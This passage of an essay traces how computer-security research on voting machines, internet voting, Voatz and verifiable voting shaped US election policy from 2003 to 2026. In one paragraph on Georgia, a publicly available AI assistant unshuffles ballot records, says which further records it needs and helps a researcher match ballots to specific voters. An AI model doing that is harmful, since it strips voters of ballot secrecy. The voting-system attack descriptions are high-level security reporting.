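Experts who endorsed a shared statement could still disagree, as the careers of Joseph Kiniry and Daniel Zimmerman show. Kiniry's name is on the 2008 statement, and Zimmerman signed the 2020 letter claiming that internet voting would not be secure in the foreseeable future. Their company, Free & Fair, later wrote the software for Tusk that the 2026 signers attacked. Money may have influenced them, but they may also have believed all along that the problem was hard and worth working on. Kiniry and Zimmerman still warn in *An open engine for checking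 ballots* that failures in remote voting may be difficult to detect. They accept much of the critics' description of the dangers but disagree about what to do while some Americans already vote by email.

### When true findings became claims of fraud

On November 13, 2020, ten days after the presidential election, Sean Hannity of Fox News broadcast a segment on Dominion Voting Systems' machines. He quoted Appel's congressional testimony and an article in which Appel had described a design flaw in one Dominion machine. Donald Trump, who had lost the election, encouraged people to watch, and his campaign shared the video, according to The Dispatch.

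Appel responded in *Did Sean Hannity misquote me?*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He wrote that the quotations were accurate, though slightly out of context, but that Hannity had confused several Dominion systems with each other. The flawed machine was not the one that Michigan and Georgia used. Appel added that a vulnerability does not mean an election was rigged, especially when almost every state has paper ballots.

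This was harder to deal with than a lie, because Appel could not retract a true finding that he had published so that people would act on it. The segment also mentioned Antrim County, Michigan, where officials had first credited some of Trump's votes to Joe Biden. Michigan's secretary of state attributed that to human error, and the county corrected the count.

Three days after the broadcast, 59 specialists signed *Scientists say no credible evidence of computer fraud in the 2020 election* (2020), including Appel, Dill, Felten, Halderman, Rivest, Simons, Kiniry and Zimmerman. The signers stood by their earlier warnings and quoted the National Academies' finding that there was no realistic way to fully secure voting computers. But they said they had never claimed that anyone had used these weaknesses to change the result of an American election.

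They then explained why showing that an election could be hacked doesn't show that it was. To change the result, an attacker has to exploit a flaw in a machine and also get past locks, procedures, and the police and intelligence agencies that watch for such attacks. Anyone who says a particular election was rigged is making an extraordinary claim and needs evidence that others can check. The specialists knew of no credible evidence that computer tampering had changed the outcome in any state. They still called for risk-limiting audits everywhere.

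For years, critics of paperless voting machines had argued that tampering might leave no trace, so a lack of evidence proved little. Trump's supporters could reply that if this was true in 2003, a lack of evidence should not reassure anyone in 2020. The statement did not address this obvious reply.

Before an election, the burden of proof should be on officials who want to use a voting system to show that it is trustworthy, because they can still choose another. After the election, it should be on people who want to throw out the result, because they would be overriding millions of votes. They need to show more than the possibility that the result is wrong, or the losers could overturn every election that used a computer.

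The rest of the answer is that most of the country had paper records. On November 12, a group of federal, state and local election officials said that every state with a close presidential result had a paper record of each vote (Michigan Public, 2020). These records let officials check the computers' count. This answer is a little weaker for Georgia, where most in-person voters use ballot-marking devices and may not have read what the machine printed.

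The officials also called the election "the most secure in American history". In *More on the Security of the 2020 US Election* (2020), Schneier, one of the 59, doubted that they had enough data to compare it with earlier elections, but found them credible on the lack of evidence that anyone had altered votes. The scientists had avoided ranking the election, which was wise because an overly reassuring claim is easy for sceptics to attack.

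The critics had not always spoken so carefully. Dill told the Senate in 2005 that the 2004 election had gone more smoothly than the one in 2000 only because the margin of victory was larger than the "margin of litigation". He also mentioned hundreds of reports of odd machine behaviour, most of which nobody had investigated. But he began the same testimony by saying that the debate should not be about whether fraud had occurred, the position the scientists took in 2020.

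Dill also said that the real purpose of an election is to convince the losers that they lost. Paper records make that possible, but the years since 2020 suggest they are not enough when a losing candidate refuses to accept them. Trump, president again, was still making claims about election security in a televised address on July 16, 2026. Pamela Smith, the president of Verified Voting, called them a "flimsy attempt to rewrite the past" in a statement listed in the group's *Paper Records News*.

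### Georgia's machines

It has been especially hard to keep flaws distinct from fraud in Georgia, the only state that uses this Dominion system everywhere. The state's ballot-marking devices print a QR code along with the chosen candidates' names, and the scanners count the code. Security researchers had criticised this for years, and in 2024 Georgia's legislators banned QR codes for the official count from July 1, 2026, but then failed to find a replacement.

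Governor Brian Kemp called a special session, and on June 23, 2026, lawmakers postponed the change until 2028 (Thanawala and Brumback, 2026, *Georgia's QR codes for counting votes will remain for midterms*). Some voting rights activists had asked for a delay because they feared confusion at the polls in November. Lawmakers also expanded risk-limiting audits. Mark Lindeman, Verified Voting's policy director and a co-author of the BRAVO audit method, said the vote gave election officials clarity after months of uncertainty.

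Delay was defensible because an audit based on the printed names addresses most of the danger specific to QR codes, and removing the codes would not make voters check those names.

A second dispute was about ballot secrecy. The scanners save an electronic record of each ballot and shuffle the records to hide who cast which. In 2022 a team that included Halderman reported a flaw that lets someone restore the original order. Anyone who also knows the order in which people voted can then match names to ballots. The flaw does not let anyone change a vote.

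Dominion, which has since become Liberty Vote under new owners, issued an update that reportedly fixes the problem. Many other places installed it, but Georgia did not. The state had installed none of the updates the company had released since 2019, according to *Georgia passed on election upgrades. A Princeton researcher exploited weakness in system* (Groves, 2026).

That researcher was Max Springer, who studies AI and had not worked on the original report. He gave the 2022 report to a publicly available AI assistant, which unshuffled ballot records from Georgia's May 2026 primary and told him what other records it needed. Using lists of early voters, it sorted ballots and possible voters into small groups, which in many cases was enough to match them. After adding scanner logs and check-in records, Springer matched most ballots to specific people. Brumback (2026) described the work and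 the state's response in *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections*.

Salleigh Grubbs, a member of the State Election Board, proposed ordering the secretary of state to install the update by mid-September. A lawyer for the secretary's office replied that the office had not certified the update, that installing it would take months and that the legislature had not paid for it. The board rejected the proposal, partly because some members doubted they had the authority. Time was short, but Georgia had known about the flaw for four years, and there will never be enough time to install an update if officials consider it only in the months before an election.

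Instead, the state is restricting access to the records. Counties now send requests for them to the secretary of state's office, which blacks out the revealing details. The office is also working with a company to scramble the order again before release. Gabriel Sterling, a senior official there, argued that someone who wanted to buy votes would find mail ballots easier to use. He may be right about vote buying, but a nosy employer or campaign could use the flaw without the voter's cooperation. Marilyn Marks, whose Coalition for Good Governance had raised the alarm about the flaw, wanted the machines to stop recording the information. Withholding records also makes it harder for outsiders to check the count, a serious drawback in a state where many people already distrust it.

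Less than two weeks before early voting began on October 13, the Georgia board's executive director asked the Trump administration to examine the state's voting machines and prohibit counting by QR code (Groves, 2026, *Georgia board asks Trump administration to investigate voting machines*). The objection to QR codes came from the researchers, but a federal ban at that point would have forced counties to change how they counted votes just before voting began.

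The researchers and the president also wanted different remedies. In August 2025, Trump had called for eliminating all voting equipment and mail-in ballots, and Verified Voting answered that no president has the authority to run elections. The scientists who wrote to governors in 2020 had asked them to expand voting by mail, and most researchers accept scanners counting paper ballots as long as people check a sample by hand.

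## Getting the findings into certification rules and law

Letters and petitions could persuade officials, but a county could keep buying paperless machines as long as its state approved them. Withdrawing that approval was the quickest way to turn a finding into a rule. In California, the secretary of state could do this alone if the decision came at least six months before the election it affected.

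### California withdraws approval twice

California had moved to electronic voting faster than most states, and more than 40 percent of its voters voted electronically in the primary of March 2, 2004. *State Blocks Digital Voting*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that a new Diebold touchscreen, the AccuVote-TSx, malfunctioned in San Diego County, and 55 percent of the polling places there opened late. In Orange County, thousands of people got the wrong ballots on machines from another vendor, Hart InterCivic. County officials blamed poor training of poll workers.

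The staff of Kevin Shelley, the secretary of state, also accused Diebold of installing software in four counties that the state had not certified. On April 30, the deadline for decisions on machines for the November election, Shelley banned the TSx and asked the attorney general to investigate the company, which disputed the accusations. The ban covered more than 14,000 machines, according to *High-Tech Voting System Is Banned in California* (Schwartz, 2004). Shelley also withdrew approval from 28,000 other touchscreens in ten counties until they improved security. He told Schwartz that he had come "real close" to banning these outright, but that advocates for disabled people strongly supported them.

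The California Secretary of State explained that year that the ten counties could regain approval by adding a paper trail that voters could check or by accepting a list of security measures. The measures included offering a paper ballot to any voter who wanted one and letting the state examine the software. Six counties had agreed within a few months, according to a later notice from the Secretary.

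Kern County, one of the four under the ban, had a fair complaint. Its registrar, Ann Barnett, wrote to Shelley that the county's machines had worked properly in March, and that it had spent nearly $5 million on them partly because the state had assured it they were approved. The Los Angeles Times reported her protest in *State Asked to Rethink E-Voting Decision*. San Diego County, which had spent more than $30 million, was better protected because its contract obliged Diebold to supply another system if the state withdrew approval.

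Shelley justified the ban by citing breakdowns at polling places and a vendor's conduct, which voters could understand without knowing about computer security. But a ban on those grounds is easy to reverse, because a vendor can repair a breakdown and submit its software for testing. In February 2006 Shelley's successor, Bruce McPherson, conditionally reapproved the TSx, as Computerwoche reported in *Diebold e-voting machines certified in California*. At the time, counties needed accessible machines to comply with the Help America Vote Act. McPherson required special security procedures and told Diebold it would eventually have to fix the known vulnerabilities to keep its approval.

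In 2007 the next secretary of state, Debra Bowen, commissioned the University of California to review the systems that counties were using, without waiting for another breakdown. The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* lists the reviewers and their reports. David Wagner, one of the four critics of SERVE, led the reviews of source code and documents. Matt Bishop of UC Davis led the "red teams", which attack a system as an intruder would. Ariel Feldman, J. Alex Halderman and Dan Wallach, who had all studied Diebold's machines from the outside, joined the source-code teams. Another team tested whether voters who had disabilities or needed another language could use the machines.

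Unlike earlier researchers, the reviewers could read the source code, the laboratories' test reports and the state's own test data. Diebold, Hart and Sequoia submitted their systems themselves, so they could not complain that the reviewers had studied an obsolete version. Election Systems & Software, or ES&S, missed the deadline for submitting the InkaVote Plus, which Los Angeles County used for disabled voters, and Bowen withdrew the system's approval for that reason alone. Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* describes this and the rest of her decision.

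The red teams compromised all three systems, as Bishop (2007) reported in *Overview of Red Team Reports*. The testers needed neither the source code nor a password to change an election's results on Sequoia's system and hide their tracks. The team that read Sequoia's code, including Sherr, Stegers and Yee (2007), found significant weaknesses throughout it.

County officials and vendors replied that the tests were unrealistic. Bishop's teams had deliberately ignored any safeguards counties might have in place. In Government Technology's *Decertification Dilemma*, Stephen Weir, president of the state's association of election clerks, said "the true test wasn't given". Paul McIntosh of the counties' association compared the review to giving inmates the key to the jail and then calling the jail unsafe. He also objected that Bowen had never consulted election officials. Hart complained that the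 researchers had "unfettered access" to its documents and code, according to ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security*.

Weir was right that such tests cannot show how likely a real attack is to succeed, but they show how much a county depends on its seals, locks and staff. That is useful to know when 58 counties each handle those differently. The objection about access is weaker, since the attack on Sequoia's system did not require the code.

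Bowen announced her decision at 11:45 p.m. on August 3, fifteen minutes before the deadline for the February 2008 presidential primary. She withdrew approval from every system under review and immediately restored most of those approvals on new terms.

| Equipment | Terms after the review |
|---|---|
| Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens | Early voting, and one machine per polling place for disabled voters; officials must hand-count every ballot cast on them |
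| Hart's electronic machine | General use, with stricter security and audits |
| Optical scanners from all three vendors | General use, with stricter security and audits |
| ES&S's InkaVote Plus | No approval until reviewed; conditional approval in January 2008 |

Counties also had to reinstall the software on every component and add seals and custody records. Bowen banned modems and wireless connections for any purpose, and ordered larger hand counts in close races.

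The scanners had security flaws too, but Bowen kept them because officials could check their counts against the ballots. She said her decisions favoured "transparency and auditability". This is close to the reasoning behind software independence, which Rivest and Wack had set out the year before. Bruce Schneier called the tests laudable but thought patching the flaws they found was pointless because others would always appear. Checking against the ballots partly met his objection, because a hand count can catch a wrong total whichever flaw caused it.

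The new terms most affected the 21 counties where everyone voted on Diebold or Sequoia touchscreens. Weir estimated that these counties would pay about $18 million to count paper ballots on the central scanners they already used for absentee votes, or about $66 million to put a scanner in each of some 10,000 polling places. Bowen's task was easier than it would have been in most states, because at least two-thirds of California's voters had already used paper in November 2006.

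The conditional approvals lasted for years. On August 27, 2019, a later secretary of state, Alex Padilla, withdrew approval for all the remaining systems from Diebold's election business, by then called Premier, according to the California Secretary of State's *Premier Election Solutions (formerly Diebold)*.

### Ohio and the argument over remedies

In May 2004, Ohio's legislature required every electronic voting machine to give voters a paper record to check, 18 months before the first half of the counties used their new equipment. By 2007, 57 of the 88 counties used touchscreens, and Jennifer Brunner, the new secretary of state, ordered a $1.9 million study of all the state's voting systems, as Niquette (2007) reported in *Brunner declares Ohio's voting systems vulnerable*.

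Brunner paid university researchers and two commercial testing firms to examine the equipment separately. The vendors cooperated and supplied their source code. She also asked election officials from both parties to review the findings, which gave them the kind of role that California's counties had wanted. In *Project EVEREST*, Brunner (2007) reported that the officials thought many of the attacks unlikely in practice, but that the systems had no safeguards that ruled them out. She concluded that none of the three systems met the computer industry's security standards.

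Her remedy went further than Bowen's. She proposed removing the scanners that counted paper ballots in polling places, as well as the touchscreens. Many people handled the memory cards that carried data between those scanners and the county's central computer. Voters would mark paper ballots by hand or with a ballot-marking device, and each county would count them all in one place. Vote centers serving five to ten precincts would replace the smaller polling places.

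Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, accepted the findings but opposed much of the remedy. In *Comment of Lawrence Norden to Cuyahoga County Board of Elections*, Norden (2007) pointed out that a scanner in the polling place warns a voter who has marked too many candidates, while a central scanner finds the mistake after she has gone home. He cited work by the political scientist Charles Stewart suggesting that such warnings had helped save about a million votes in 2004. Voters in low-income and minority areas had gained most. Norden also warned that without separate totals from each precinct, one programming error or dishonest insider could alter a whole county's result, and Brunner had not recommended an audit that would catch it.

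Brunner had partly anticipated the first objection. Each vote center would have two scanners that could check a ballot for mistakes without counting it. But voters would have to choose to use them, and the people most likely to make a mistake may not know they need to check.

Norden himself recommended reminding voters to check the paper trail, keeping emergency paper ballots ready and starting audits. If Cuyahoga County later replaced its touchscreens, he wanted a scanner in every polling place. David Dill's petition had recommended much the same arrangement in 2003, and it seems the better policy because it deals with the security problem while keeping the protection against voters' mistakes. Neither the red teams nor the source-code reviewers could have settled this dispute, because it depended on how voters fill in ballots.

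Whether a system was certified also depended heavily on the state. Ohio published its findings on December 14, 2007. Three days later Colorado's secretary of state, Mike Coffman, announced the results of court-ordered tests. Only a Premier system passed completely, according to the Colorado Secretary of State's *Coffman Completes Electronic Voting Equipment Tests* (2007). Premier had also made one of the systems that failed in Ohio. The two states may have examined different versions, but their conflicting results would have given county officials little guidance on what to buy.

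### Congress

A federal law could have required voter-verified paper records in every state. Representative Rush Holt of New Jersey sponsored bills to do this in 2003 and 2007, and Senators Hillary Clinton and Bob Graham proposed one in March 2004. None became law. The 2007 bill got through committee but never came to a vote in the full House.

Part of the reason was that the groups lawmakers listened to on elections disagreed. The League of Women Voters had lobbied against a paper-ballot bill, and many disability advocates defended touchscreens. Cost may have been another reason, judging by the sums California's counties faced in 2007. Congress had paid states to replace punch cards, and many counties had only just spent the money by then. A paper requirement would have forced some of them to buy equipment again or to add the printers that had already caused problems.

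Lawmakers moved more readily on internet voting, where no county had equipment to lose. When Paul Wolfowitz cancelled SERVE in January 2004, the Pentagon was still under an order from Congress to hold a trial. That autumn, in the defense act for fiscal 2005, Congress dropped the requirement for the November 2004 election. It postponed any later trial until a new agency, the Election Assistance Commission, had issued guidelines and certified that it would help with the trial, as the Congressional Research Service explained in *The Uniformed and Overseas Citizens Absentee Voting Act*. Congress did not repeal the requirement until the defense act for fiscal 2015.

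In between, Congress adopted the distinction SERVE's critics had drawn between sending ballots out and returning them. The Military and Overseas Voter Empowerment (MOVE) Act of 2009 required states to offer these voters blank ballots electronically and to send them at least 45 days before a federal election if voters had asked in time. It did not require states to accept marked ballots electronically. The Pentagon had to arrange to collect marked ballots from troops overseas and deliver them to election offices. The act addressed the delay, which was the best argument for internet voting, without putting votes online. It also permitted the Pentagon to run pilots of new voting technology, so the later repeal ended an obligation but did not forbid another trial.

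### Federal standards

The Help America Vote Act created the Election Assistance Commission in 2002 to write voluntary standards for voting systems and to run a federal certification programme. Vendors submit their systems to private laboratories that the commission has accredited. The commission soon confirmed some of the researchers' doubts about the older laboratories. In 2006 it temporarily barred one of them, Ciber, which could not show that it had done all the required tests, and later rejected its application for accreditation. According to Brunner, Ciber had helped to certify more than half of all nationally approved systems.

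The commission issued the first version of its Voluntary Voting System Guidelines in 2005, a year before Rivest and Wack defined software independence. It revised them in 2015, but no vendor ever submitted a system under that revision. Version 2.0, which the commission adopted in February 2021, was the first to require software independence. It also keeps voting systems off outside networks and tightly limits wireless equipment.

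Under these rules, a voting system that receives ballots over the internet cannot be federally certified. The rules do not prohibit such systems, however, because vendors choose whether to apply for certification and states decide whether to require it. Some states require full federal certification, others require only testing by an accredited laboratory, and some use no part of the federal programme.

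It took almost two decades to get from the definition to a finished product. The commission accredited the first laboratory for version 2.0 in December 2022 and received the first application two months later. It certified a Hart system in July 2025 and a Smartmatic system that November. In May 2026, five manufacturers had systems in testing or had applied, and the commission's advisory bodies were already commenting on a draft of version 2.1. These dates come from the commission's report to Congress, included with the testimony of Commissioner Hovland (2026) in *Hearing on Examining Best Practices for Strengthening Election Security*.

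Meanwhile, counties were using equipment certified under the 2005 guidelines or older ones, or with no federal certification. The commission estimated that replacing all the country's voting equipment with version 2.0 systems in 2028 would cost about $2.71 billion. It expected counties to replace more than half of their equipment between 2026 and 2032, though not always with systems that meet the new version. Hovland told the subcommittee that the commission's technology and field services team had ten people to serve more than 8,000 election jurisdictions, and that the commission's funding had fallen by 15 percent in the previous fiscal year.

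The slow pace has drawbacks, but it also means the federal requirement cannot have caused the spread of paper, because most counties had already switched by the time anyone could buy a system certified as software-independent. The requirement is better understood as a safeguard against a return to paperless voting.

### Four agencies on electronic return

Internet voting returned to the agenda in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic made polling places risky and several states planned to let voters with disabilities use it. In early May, the Election Assistance Commission, the FBI, the standards agency NIST, and the Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sent states an eight-page assessment. They recommended returning ballots on paper because they considered electronic return "high-risk even with controls in place", NPR (2020) reported from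 a leaked copy.

The phrase about controls is the most important part of the argument because vendors usually answer a list of threats with a list of protections, such as encryption, identity checks and monitoring. The agencies considered such protections and still rated the remaining risk as high. One of their examples was an attacker who intercepts a ballot on its way to the election office and alters it. They also warned that attacks could "occur at scale", the argument that the 2000 workshop and the critics of SERVE had relied on.

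The agencies marked the assessment "For Official Use Only", so legislators and voters could not read its reasoning unless they found a leaked copy. CyberScoop reported that the agencies also described election officials, in a joint public statement, as "best positioned to evaluate the risks". That deference was probably unavoidable, since states run their own elections, but it left them free to disregard the warning.

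The four agencies made the document public for the 2024 elections. CISA's *Risk Management for Electronic Ballot Delivery, Marking, and Return* describes the guidance as still in effect. Keeping the document restricted for four years had done the agencies little good, because the leak had already revealed its conclusion and vendors could dismiss that conclusion more easily while the reasoning was hidden. Once it was public, critics could point officials to the government's own assessment instead of a letter from computer scientists whom a vendor could call biased.

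The U.S. Election Assistance Commission has since worked on the part of the process that the agencies thought manageable, sending blank ballots to voters electronically. Its *Voluntary Electronic Ballot Delivery Requirements* (2025) is a draft from June that the commission's website still listed as "coming soon" in December. The draft requires systems, among other things, to offer a login with at least two identifying items and to import voter lists in a common format. The commission says appropriate security measures can effectively reduce the risks of delivery.

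The draft explicitly excludes the return of marked ballots, though the commission acknowledges that some election offices build return into the same website. This boundary is consistent with the 2020 assessment, but a vendor could truthfully advertise that its website met the federal requirements for delivery, and a county clerk might assume that they covered ballot return too. A sentence requiring vendors to disclose the exclusion would help.

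In May 2026, the U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Electronic Ballot Delivery (EBD) Systems* (2026) still described even the electronic delivery of blank ballots as a field without federal standards, although states had been doing it under the MOVE Act for more than 15 years. That spring, the commission's *Request for Comment* (2026) also asked for comments on national standards for election audits, which would be voluntary as well.

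### The spread of paper in numbers

In January 2003, nearly one in five U.S. precincts had paperless touchscreens, and federal money was about to pay for more. By 2024, only 1.2 percent of election jurisdictions used paperless machines, while 8.9 percent used electronic machines with a paper trail and 86.4 percent used scanners. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *2024 EAVS Data Brief* reports these 2024 figures from a survey of 6,461 jurisdictions.

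The figures for the two dates use different units, and jurisdictions vary widely in size, so the fall from about 20 percent to 1.2 percent exaggerates the change for voters. The 2026 forecast by Adler and colleagues implies that about 4 percent of voters would still lack a paper trail, more than three times the share of jurisdictions. Louisiana probably accounts for much of what remains, since it has 64 parishes, its equivalent of counties, and 1.2 percent of the jurisdictions in the survey is about 78.

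In the 2024 survey, 40 states and territories reported an audit of the vote count, and 17 reported a risk-limiting audit.

### What caused the change

Researchers were not the only people pushing towards paper, and several other causes could explain much of the timing.

Officials acted faster on machine failures than on laboratory attacks. Shelley's 2004 ban followed trouble in the March primary. When Bowen explained why she had ordered her review, she mentioned a North Carolina precinct where a system set up to hold 3,200 votes had received more than 7,000. By her account, some 4,000 people lost their votes, a failure that anyone could see without technical expertise. Maryland, which had less visible trouble but more published evidence of insecurity, kept its Diebold touchscreens.

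Money and the age of the equipment mattered just as much. The Help America Vote Act paid for the paperless machines, and for several years the counties that had bought them could hardly afford to replace them as critics urged. The commission found that counties have historically replaced equipment after about 9.7 years, so machines bought between 2003 and 2006 would have been due for replacement from about 2013 to 2016, regardless of security concerns. Hovland told Congress that states have used federal security grants since 2018 to replace paperless systems. The commission calls funding the most important means of bringing about change. It has an interest in saying so because it distributes the money, but the experience of the counties in California and Ohio supports the claim.

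Russian interference in the 2016 election gave Congress a reason to provide those grants. It also weakened the defence that nobody had ever shown tampering in a real election. There is no evidence that Russian hackers changed votes, but officials could no longer treat capable foreign attackers as a worry only for academics. The critics had warned of such attackers since 2000, with little effect on what counties bought.

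Cost alone explains less. The 2003 petition had already pointed out that scanners cost about the same per vote as touchscreens, so counties could have avoided a second purchase by choosing paper first. Cost did delay the switch to paper once counties had bought touchscreens.

These causes mostly explain when counties replaced their machines, but not why the replacements used paper. A county with worn-out touchscreens, a federal grant and a fear of Russian hackers could have bought newer touchscreens with better encryption, which is roughly what Diebold recommended in 2006. But by then researchers had persuaded many officials that no amount of testing could make up for the lack of a record that voters had checked. By Dill's count, nearly half the states had written that view into law by June 2005, more than a year before the Princeton demonstration and two years before the reviews in California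 and Ohio. The campaign's largest contribution was probably to settle what counted as an acceptable machine before counties had the money to buy one.

The evidence that the research changed policy is only circumstantial. Machine breakdowns, studies and lobbying occurred in the same states within the same few years, and California, which acted first, also had unusually determined secretaries of state and many voters already used to paper. Louisiana had access to the same research and still votes on paperless machines.

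Internet voting is a better test of what the researchers could do alone. When the Pentagon cancelled SERVE, internet voting had produced no public breakdown like San Diego's, and there were no old machines to replace. The critics won quickly at the Pentagon, and four federal agencies eventually agreed with them. But the agencies can only advise, the standards are voluntary, and a state can accept marked ballots by email without any certification.

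## Answering blockchain voting, phone apps and verifiable internet voting

Because each state decides whether to accept ballots online, a company with a new product needs only one willing state. Voatz, a private Boston company, found one in 2018, when West Virginia let some voters, mainly soldiers overseas, use the company's phone app in the midterm elections. One county in Utah, two in Oregon and the city of Denver also piloted the app.

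By then, critics had been warning for almost twenty years that a hostile program on a phone or a server could silently change many votes at once. Voatz said it had an answer to this objection.

### Voatz in West Virginia

A Voatz voter entered her email address and phone number, chose an eight-digit PIN, photographed her identity card and recorded her face, which an outside company compared with the card. She then marked her ballot on the screen and submitted it. Voatz said it stored the vote on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers copy and update together so that no single computer can change an old entry unnoticed. It also said the app would not accept votes on a phone that someone had tampered with.

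Voatz declined to publish a full description of its system, citing its intellectual property. When a University of Michigan researcher examined the running app in 2018, the company reported it to the authorities, and the FBI investigated the researcher. In February 2020, Specter, Koppel and Weitzner of MIT published the first public security analysis of the system, *The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain*. They did the work without touching the company's servers. They downloaded the Android app from Google's store, converted it back into readable code and worked out what responses it needed from a server. Then they wrote a substitute server of about 1,200 lines and ran mock elections on their own phones.

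The app included a commercial program to detect tampering and alert Voatz, but the researchers disabled it with four lines of code. An attacker with full control of a phone could do the same, then show the voter her own choices while submitting different ones. Someone who copied the app's data could also find the eight-digit PIN with a laptop in about two days, because there are only 100 million possible PINs and nothing limited the number of guesses.

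Another attack did not require access to the phone. With each vote, the app sent the chosen candidate's full description, so a longer description made a longer message. Encryption hid the message's content but not its length, so someone watching a café's wireless network could work out the vote.

The researchers assumed the best case for the blockchain, that Voatz recorded every message on it and nobody could alter the record. Even then, it did not protect the vote, because the app first sent the ballot to an ordinary Voatz server, which could pass on a different one. The app received no proof of what the blockchain held. Its code included a scanner for verifying votes, but this only displayed a message that verification was "not yet supported". In Denver's 2019 audit, the auditors mainly compared blockchain entries with ballot images that Voatz's own server had generated.

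Voatz replied that the researchers had used an app at least 27 versions old, had never connected to the real servers and had "fabricated an imagined version" of them. It accused them of bad faith and of trying to spread fear. It also pointed out that its nine government pilots, with fewer than 600 voters in all, had produced no reported problems. According to MeriTalk, the researchers answered that theirs had been the latest Android version as of January 14, 2020. Voatz repeated its complaints at greater length that July in *A Brief Technical Analysis of Claims Made by Some Researchers from MIT* (2020).

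The complaint about the servers was partly fair, because nobody outside the company could know how they behaved. Diebold had made a similar point in 2003. But the attacks on the phone didn't depend on the servers, and the claim about the blockchain rested on what the app sent and received. Pilots will usually turn up no problems if votes can change without anyone noticing.

Voatz had already let an outside firm read its servers' code. In December 2019, the company and Tusk Philanthropies, Bradley Tusk's foundation, which had paid election costs for the pilots, hired the security firm Trail of Bits. Its reviewers read more than 168,000 lines of source code, though they never got the code for the audit portal or a running test system. Trail of Bits' *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (2020) confirmed the problems the MIT team had reported and listed 79 findings, a third of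 them severe. Of the 48 technical findings, Voatz had fixed eight and partly fixed six. The reviewers also thought the code was clearly written and free of most common mistakes.

As far as Trail of Bits knew, none of four earlier security assessments had covered Voatz's server software. The firm also pointed to an August 2019 report by the National Cybersecurity Center that seemed to address security but had only confirmed that the app met its users' needs. An official who heard that experts had assessed Voatz several times could easily have missed these limits.

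On February 28, 2020, West Virginia dropped Voatz for its May primary. Donald Kersey, a lawyer for the secretary of state, said the MIT analysis "gave us enough pause", according to MIT CSAIL's *After release of MIT security report, West Virginia will no longer use*. The state switched to an online ballot portal from Democracy Live, a Seattle company. Collier (2020) reported for NBC News that disabled voters would use it to print ballots and mail them. But the portal could also submit a marked ballot online, according to Route Fifty's *West Virginia Scraps Voatz Mobile Voting App* (2020). That September, the West Virginia Secretary of State was still announcing electronic voting for the military.

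The study persuaded the state to change vendors but not to give up internet voting. Attacking one product usually has this weakness, which the four critics of SERVE had avoided by arguing that no builder could have succeeded.

Voatz also tried to make such studies riskier. In September 2020 it filed a brief with the U.S. Supreme Court in *Van Buren v. United States*, arguing for a broad reading of the federal computer hacking law. Security researchers responded in an open letter, *Response to Voatz's Supreme Court Amicus Brief* (2020), that this would harm good-faith research.

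### What a blockchain can protect

*Going from bad to worse* (Park, Specter and colleagues, 2021), which Ronald Rivest co-wrote, made the case against blockchain voting in general, since Voatz might simply have used the technology badly. It concluded that voting over the internet or on a blockchain would greatly increase the risk of undetectable, nationwide election failures. A blockchain leaves all the dangers of online voting in place and may add some of its own.

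A blockchain protects a vote only after it is recorded. If a malicious program on the phone changes a vote for Smith to a vote for Jones, the blockchain will preserve the vote for Jones. It also cannot stop a flood of traffic from blocking voters from the app.

The one job a blockchain could do in an election is to keep a public list of encrypted ballots that nobody can secretly alter. Educated Guesswork's *Surprise, blockchains won't fix Internet voting* finds little benefit in this use. Blockchains let people agree on a record without trusting anyone, but an election already has an authority that decides who may vote and publishes the result. If officials post the list openly, parties and newspapers can keep copies and notice any change.

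A blockchain does not necessarily remove the need to trust someone. Voatz ran its ledger on 32 computers in data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. Specter and colleagues pointed out that either company could have added machines unnoticed and taken control of the ledger.

### Letting voters check an encrypted vote

End-to-end verifiable internet voting is a more serious answer to the old objection because its designers assume that the software may tamper with votes. Voters can detect tampering by checking that the phone encrypted the vote they chose and that the election office received it, and anyone can check that the office counted the votes it received.

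The hard part is checking the phone without producing a receipt that a vote buyer could use. One well-known solution, the cast-or-check method or "Benaloh challenge", works like this:

1. The voter chooses Smith. Her phone encrypts the vote using a random number and shows her a short code computed from the encrypted ballot. The phone can no longer change the ballot without changing the code.
2. The phone asks whether she wants to cast this ballot or check it.
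3. If she checks it, the phone reveals the random number. She uses a second device to encrypt a vote for Smith with the same number and sees whether she gets the same code.
4. The phone throws the checked ballot away, because the random number would prove to anyone how she had voted. She starts again with a new random number and can check as often as she likes.
5. When she casts a ballot, the phone never reveals its random number. She can look for her code on a public list of encrypted ballots.

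The phone has to commit itself before it knows whether she will check, so each time it cheats it risks getting caught.

A toy example from Keeler and Smyth shows why the phone cannot lie its way out. The election office publishes the numbers 23, 5 and 8. To encrypt a vote for candidate *m* with the random number *r*, the phone calculates two numbers and keeps only the remainders after dividing by 23:

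$$c_1 = 5^r \bmod 23, \qquad c_2 = 5^m \cdot 8^r \bmod 23$$

Encrypting a vote for candidate 2 with the random number 3 gives (10, 12). Suppose the voter chooses candidate 2 but a hostile phone encrypts a vote for candidate 1 with the same random number, which gives (10, 7). If she asks for a check, the phone has to reveal its random number. The number 3 is the only one of the 22 possible random numbers that gives a first number of 10, and with 3 a vote for candidate 2 should end in 12. Her second device finds a 7 instead and reports a mismatch. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work backwards from the encrypted ballot to the vote.

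After the election, officials have to count the ballots without linking any of them to a voter. In some systems they combine the encrypted votes and decrypt only the total. In others, several trustees shuffle the encrypted ballots and then jointly decrypt them. Either way, they publish a mathematical proof that they did it correctly, which anyone can check.

### Why catching a cheat is not enough

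In their January 2026 letter, published through Princeton CITP, 21 computer scientists listed five weaknesses of verifiable internet voting systems and said every such system had at least one. The program that checks the vote for the voter may be infected too. Systems that give voters no receipt are complicated. The best of these check only ballots that the voter will not cast, which most people find baffling. The checking program has to run separately from the voting app, and few people will bother to use it. Finally, a voter who catches the system cheating cannot prove it to anyone.

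The last weakness is the most important, because few checks are needed to detect an attack. If 5 percent of voters check and malicious software changes 100 votes, the chance that at least one voter notices is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99 percent. The table assumes that voters check at random, their second devices are not compromised, and everyone who finds a mismatch complains.

| Votes the attacker tries to change | Share of voters who check | Chance that someone notices | Average number of complaints | Changed votes that get through |
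|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 99.4% | 5 | 95 |
| 100 | 1% | 63% | 1 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1% | over 99.9% | 10 | 990 |

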